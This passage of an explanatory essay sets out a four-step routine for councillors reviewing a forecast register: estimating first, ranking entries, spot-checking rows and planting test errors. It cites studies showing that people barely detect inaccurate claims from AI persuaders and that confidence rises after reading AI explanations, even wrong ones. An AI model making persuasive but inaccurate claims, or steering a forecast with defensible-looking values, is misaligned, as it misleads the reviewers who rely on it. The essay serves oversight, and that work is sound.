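In the insulation register, higher values always favour the plan. The values' positions in their ranges are 75% for crews, 75% for working months, 60% for homes per crew and 83% for the pass rate, an average of 73%. If honest values were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranges, only about one register in twenty would average this high. Registers with linked entries would do so more often, so the result justifies asking for an explanation but doesn't prove steering.

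Take-up is at 41%, which is slightly cautious, but a higher take-up would not have raised this forecast. An adviser who wanted to look balanced could be cautious where it makes no difference to the forecast, so the reviewer should average only the entries that affect the verdict.

The last task is suspecting that someone is steering the forecast on purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". People's feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If people can't sense false claims, they are even less likely to sense steering that uses defensible values. The log of runs and the rules for setting ranges give reviewers better evidence of steering than their own impressions do.

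### A review routine

These results suggest a routine with four steps. Each step has some support of its own, but the combination is a judgement.

First, reviewers make their own estimates before they read the register. Each councillor receives only the plan and writes down how many crews the city will get, how long the contracts will take, and what could go wrong. A councillor who has written "six months" for the contracts is likely to question the adviser's estimate of three. The council can also compare the councillors' lists of what could go wrong with the register to look for missing rows.

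The evidence for having reviewers estimate first comes mainly from the third apartment experiment, in which everyone did so. The researchers inferred the benefit by comparing that experiment with their others, not by randomly assigning people to estimate first or later. Barron and Fries, however, found that forming a view first did not protect investors from a slanted story. Estimating first may therefore help reviewers notice an odd entry but not help them resist a persuasive account of it.

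The second step is to show reviewers only a few entries, ranked by effect. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw a formula with all eight inputs did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices, though the researchers noticed this only afterwards. For the insulation plan, the ranking should follow the tests of pairs and put the pass rate above take-up, with the remaining entries in an appendix.

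An adviser could hide a bad entry in that appendix, so the third step is to check a random sample of all the rows against the original documents. The reviewer should read the contractors' letters before the adviser's explanation of them. Suppose 4 of 20 entries are wrong and the council checks 5 at random. If reviewers catch wrong entries as often as the people who had the full article did, the council has about a 58% chance of finding at least one error. If they catch them only as often as the people who read AI explanations did, the chance is about 35%. Both chances are probably lower when the values are only slanted.

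Web searches are not a substitute for the documents. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching online, even when the answers were wrong.

Reviewers should record their verdicts separately before they discuss them. When Carro and colleagues combined individual judgements after a debate and gave more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards.

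The fourth step is to test the reviewers with planted errors. Someone outside the review changes a few entries in a copy of the register, keeps a sealed list of the changes and reverses them before the vote. The council could easily borrow the method of Irons and colleagues, who asked an AI for plausible wrong answers, then edited them to match the right ones in style and detail. The council should plant more than wrong numbers. For example, it could delete the row for working months from one copy and raise every capacity entry slightly in another.

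If reviewers find 6 of 10 planted errors and also 3 real ones, they have probably found about 60% of the real errors. There would then be about five real errors in all, with two still in the register. This estimate is rough, because finding 6 of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 26% to 88%, so the council should combine results from several reviews. The estimate of remaining errors will also be too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones.

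The test should also count false alarms. In Irons and colleagues' study, people who saw three paragraphs caught the most errors, but by the same arithmetic they rejected about 16% of the correct answers. If 90% of a register's entries are sound, a reviewer who accepts everything is right 90% of the time, and a suspicious reviewer can easily do worse. People in Recchia and colleagues' first study scored lower than they would have by accepting every answer, even though the AI was right only three times in four. The number of false alarms the council should tolerate depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Rechecking a sound entry may take an afternoon, whereas missing a bad one could leave the city thousands of homes short.
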